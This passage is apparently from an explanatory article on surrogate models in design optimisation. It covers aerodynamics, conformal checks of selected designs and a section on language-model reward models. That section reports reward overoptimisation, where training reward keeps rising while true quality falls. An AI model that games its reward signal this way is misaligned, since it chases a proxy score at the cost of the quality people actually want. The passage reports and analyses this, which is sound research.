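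The experiments used design tasks from machine learning, such as choosing a model's settings, because every true value could be computed in advance. On one task, two linear surrogates built the same way overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. When each was used to choose the best of 1,000 candidates, the first never selected such an overestimated candidate, while the second always did. In another experiment, a surrogate trained only on the worse half of the candidates predicted a score of 0.43 for its selected candidate, whose true score was 0.34.

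The failure rate also depended on the type of surrogate. Random forests and nearest-neighbour averages overestimated up to a third of random candidates on one task, yet their failure rate fell to zero as the search widened. This is probably because both return averages of training outputs, so their predictions can't exceed the best output in the table. Falling back on the average makes a surrogate uninformative far from the data, but it also avoids steering an optimiser there. A linear surrogate's predictions keep rising outside the data, and on the hardest task the candidate that linear surrogates picked from a pool of 1,000 was overestimated every time.

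*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) studies the aerodynamics group's situation, where a designer has a fixed table and can't run more evaluations. It identifies the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs as the main source of error. The best designs are by definition unusual, so a table of ordinary designs contains few like them.

### Reward models

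Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to give responses with a high predicted reward. The reward model is a surrogate for human judgement, fitted to a fixed number of comparisons.

Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as optimisation continues, the true reward rises and then falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern with a reward based on a list of written criteria. In a test on medical questions, the score that measured real quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training reward kept rising to 72%.

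Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much improvement a fixed number of comparisons M can support. In their model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. A response that appears in no comparison looks average, so only the compared responses, at most 2M of them, can help. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given request, the expected gain over an average response is at most

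σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K measures how far training may move the language model from its original behaviour. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the limit set by the data is 5.2σ. Twice as many comparisons would raise it only to 5.3σ. In experiments with a large reward model in place of human judges, the predicted dependence on √(ln M) fitted the results closely.

This limit holds for every way of fitting the reward model, but the true reward doesn't have to decline once training reaches the limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose error is the same everywhere still ranks all responses correctly, so selecting by it does no damage. Optimisation does harm when the errors are larger for the responses it favours.

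### Testing the designs that the optimiser selects

In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an optimiser adjusted the shape and controls of a small glider using NeuralFoil, a neural surrogate for airfoil simulations. With no limit on the surrogate's uncertainty, the optimiser moved towards shapes for which the predictions were unreliable. The paper's remedy is to accept only designs for which NeuralFoil's confidence is high enough in every flight condition the glider meets.

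*ShapeBench* (2026) used the same surrogate to minimise drag over several flight conditions at once, then recalculated the results with XFOIL, an established airfoil program. For the four best optimisation methods, the surrogate's results differed from XFOIL's by at most 0.5%, and XFOIL ranked the designs in the same order. Optimisation therefore doesn't always lead to designs where the surrogate has large errors, but the recalculation was needed to establish that here.

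Fath Lipaei and colleagues generated 16,384 wings and rejected any that were too far from the training data. They judged the rest by the unfavourable ends of the conformal intervals instead of by the predictions. They fixed a list of 20 of the best designs before running 60 new simulations, one for each wing at each of three speeds. The error was 0.023 of a standard deviation, about the same as on ordinary test wings, and the intervals contained all the outputs in 58 of the 60 cases. These results depend on dense data and on a search that compared a fixed set of wings within the range of the training data instead of repeatedly changing designs to get higher predictions.

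The new simulations were necessary because the conformal guarantee does not extend to designs that an optimiser has selected. Ma and Zhao calibrated a conformal lower limit on 120 true evaluations of random candidates, setting it to fail at most 20% of the time. For selected candidates, it failed up to 99% of the time. They also calibrated a limit on 120 true evaluations of selected candidates, repeatedly drawing a pool and evaluating only the candidate the surrogate ranked highest. This limit failed at most 15% of the time.

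Jakeman and colleagues note that a surrogate for design needs to be accurate only along the path the optimiser takes, which is a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere. But nobody knows the path in advance, so some of the simulation budget has to be kept for checking the designs the optimiser selects. If 300 selected designs all pass this check, the failure rate for designs selected in the same way is probably below 1%.

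The aerodynamics group has no simulations left, but it can test the selection step on its held-back rows. It can divide 1,000 of them into ten pools of 100, use the surrogate to pick the wing with the best predicted ratio in each pool, and compare the ten predictions with the recorded ratios. If most of the chosen wings fall well short of their predictions, the group has good reason not to optimise over this surrogate. Ten successes would be weaker evidence, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26% and would apply only to choices among wings like those already in the table.
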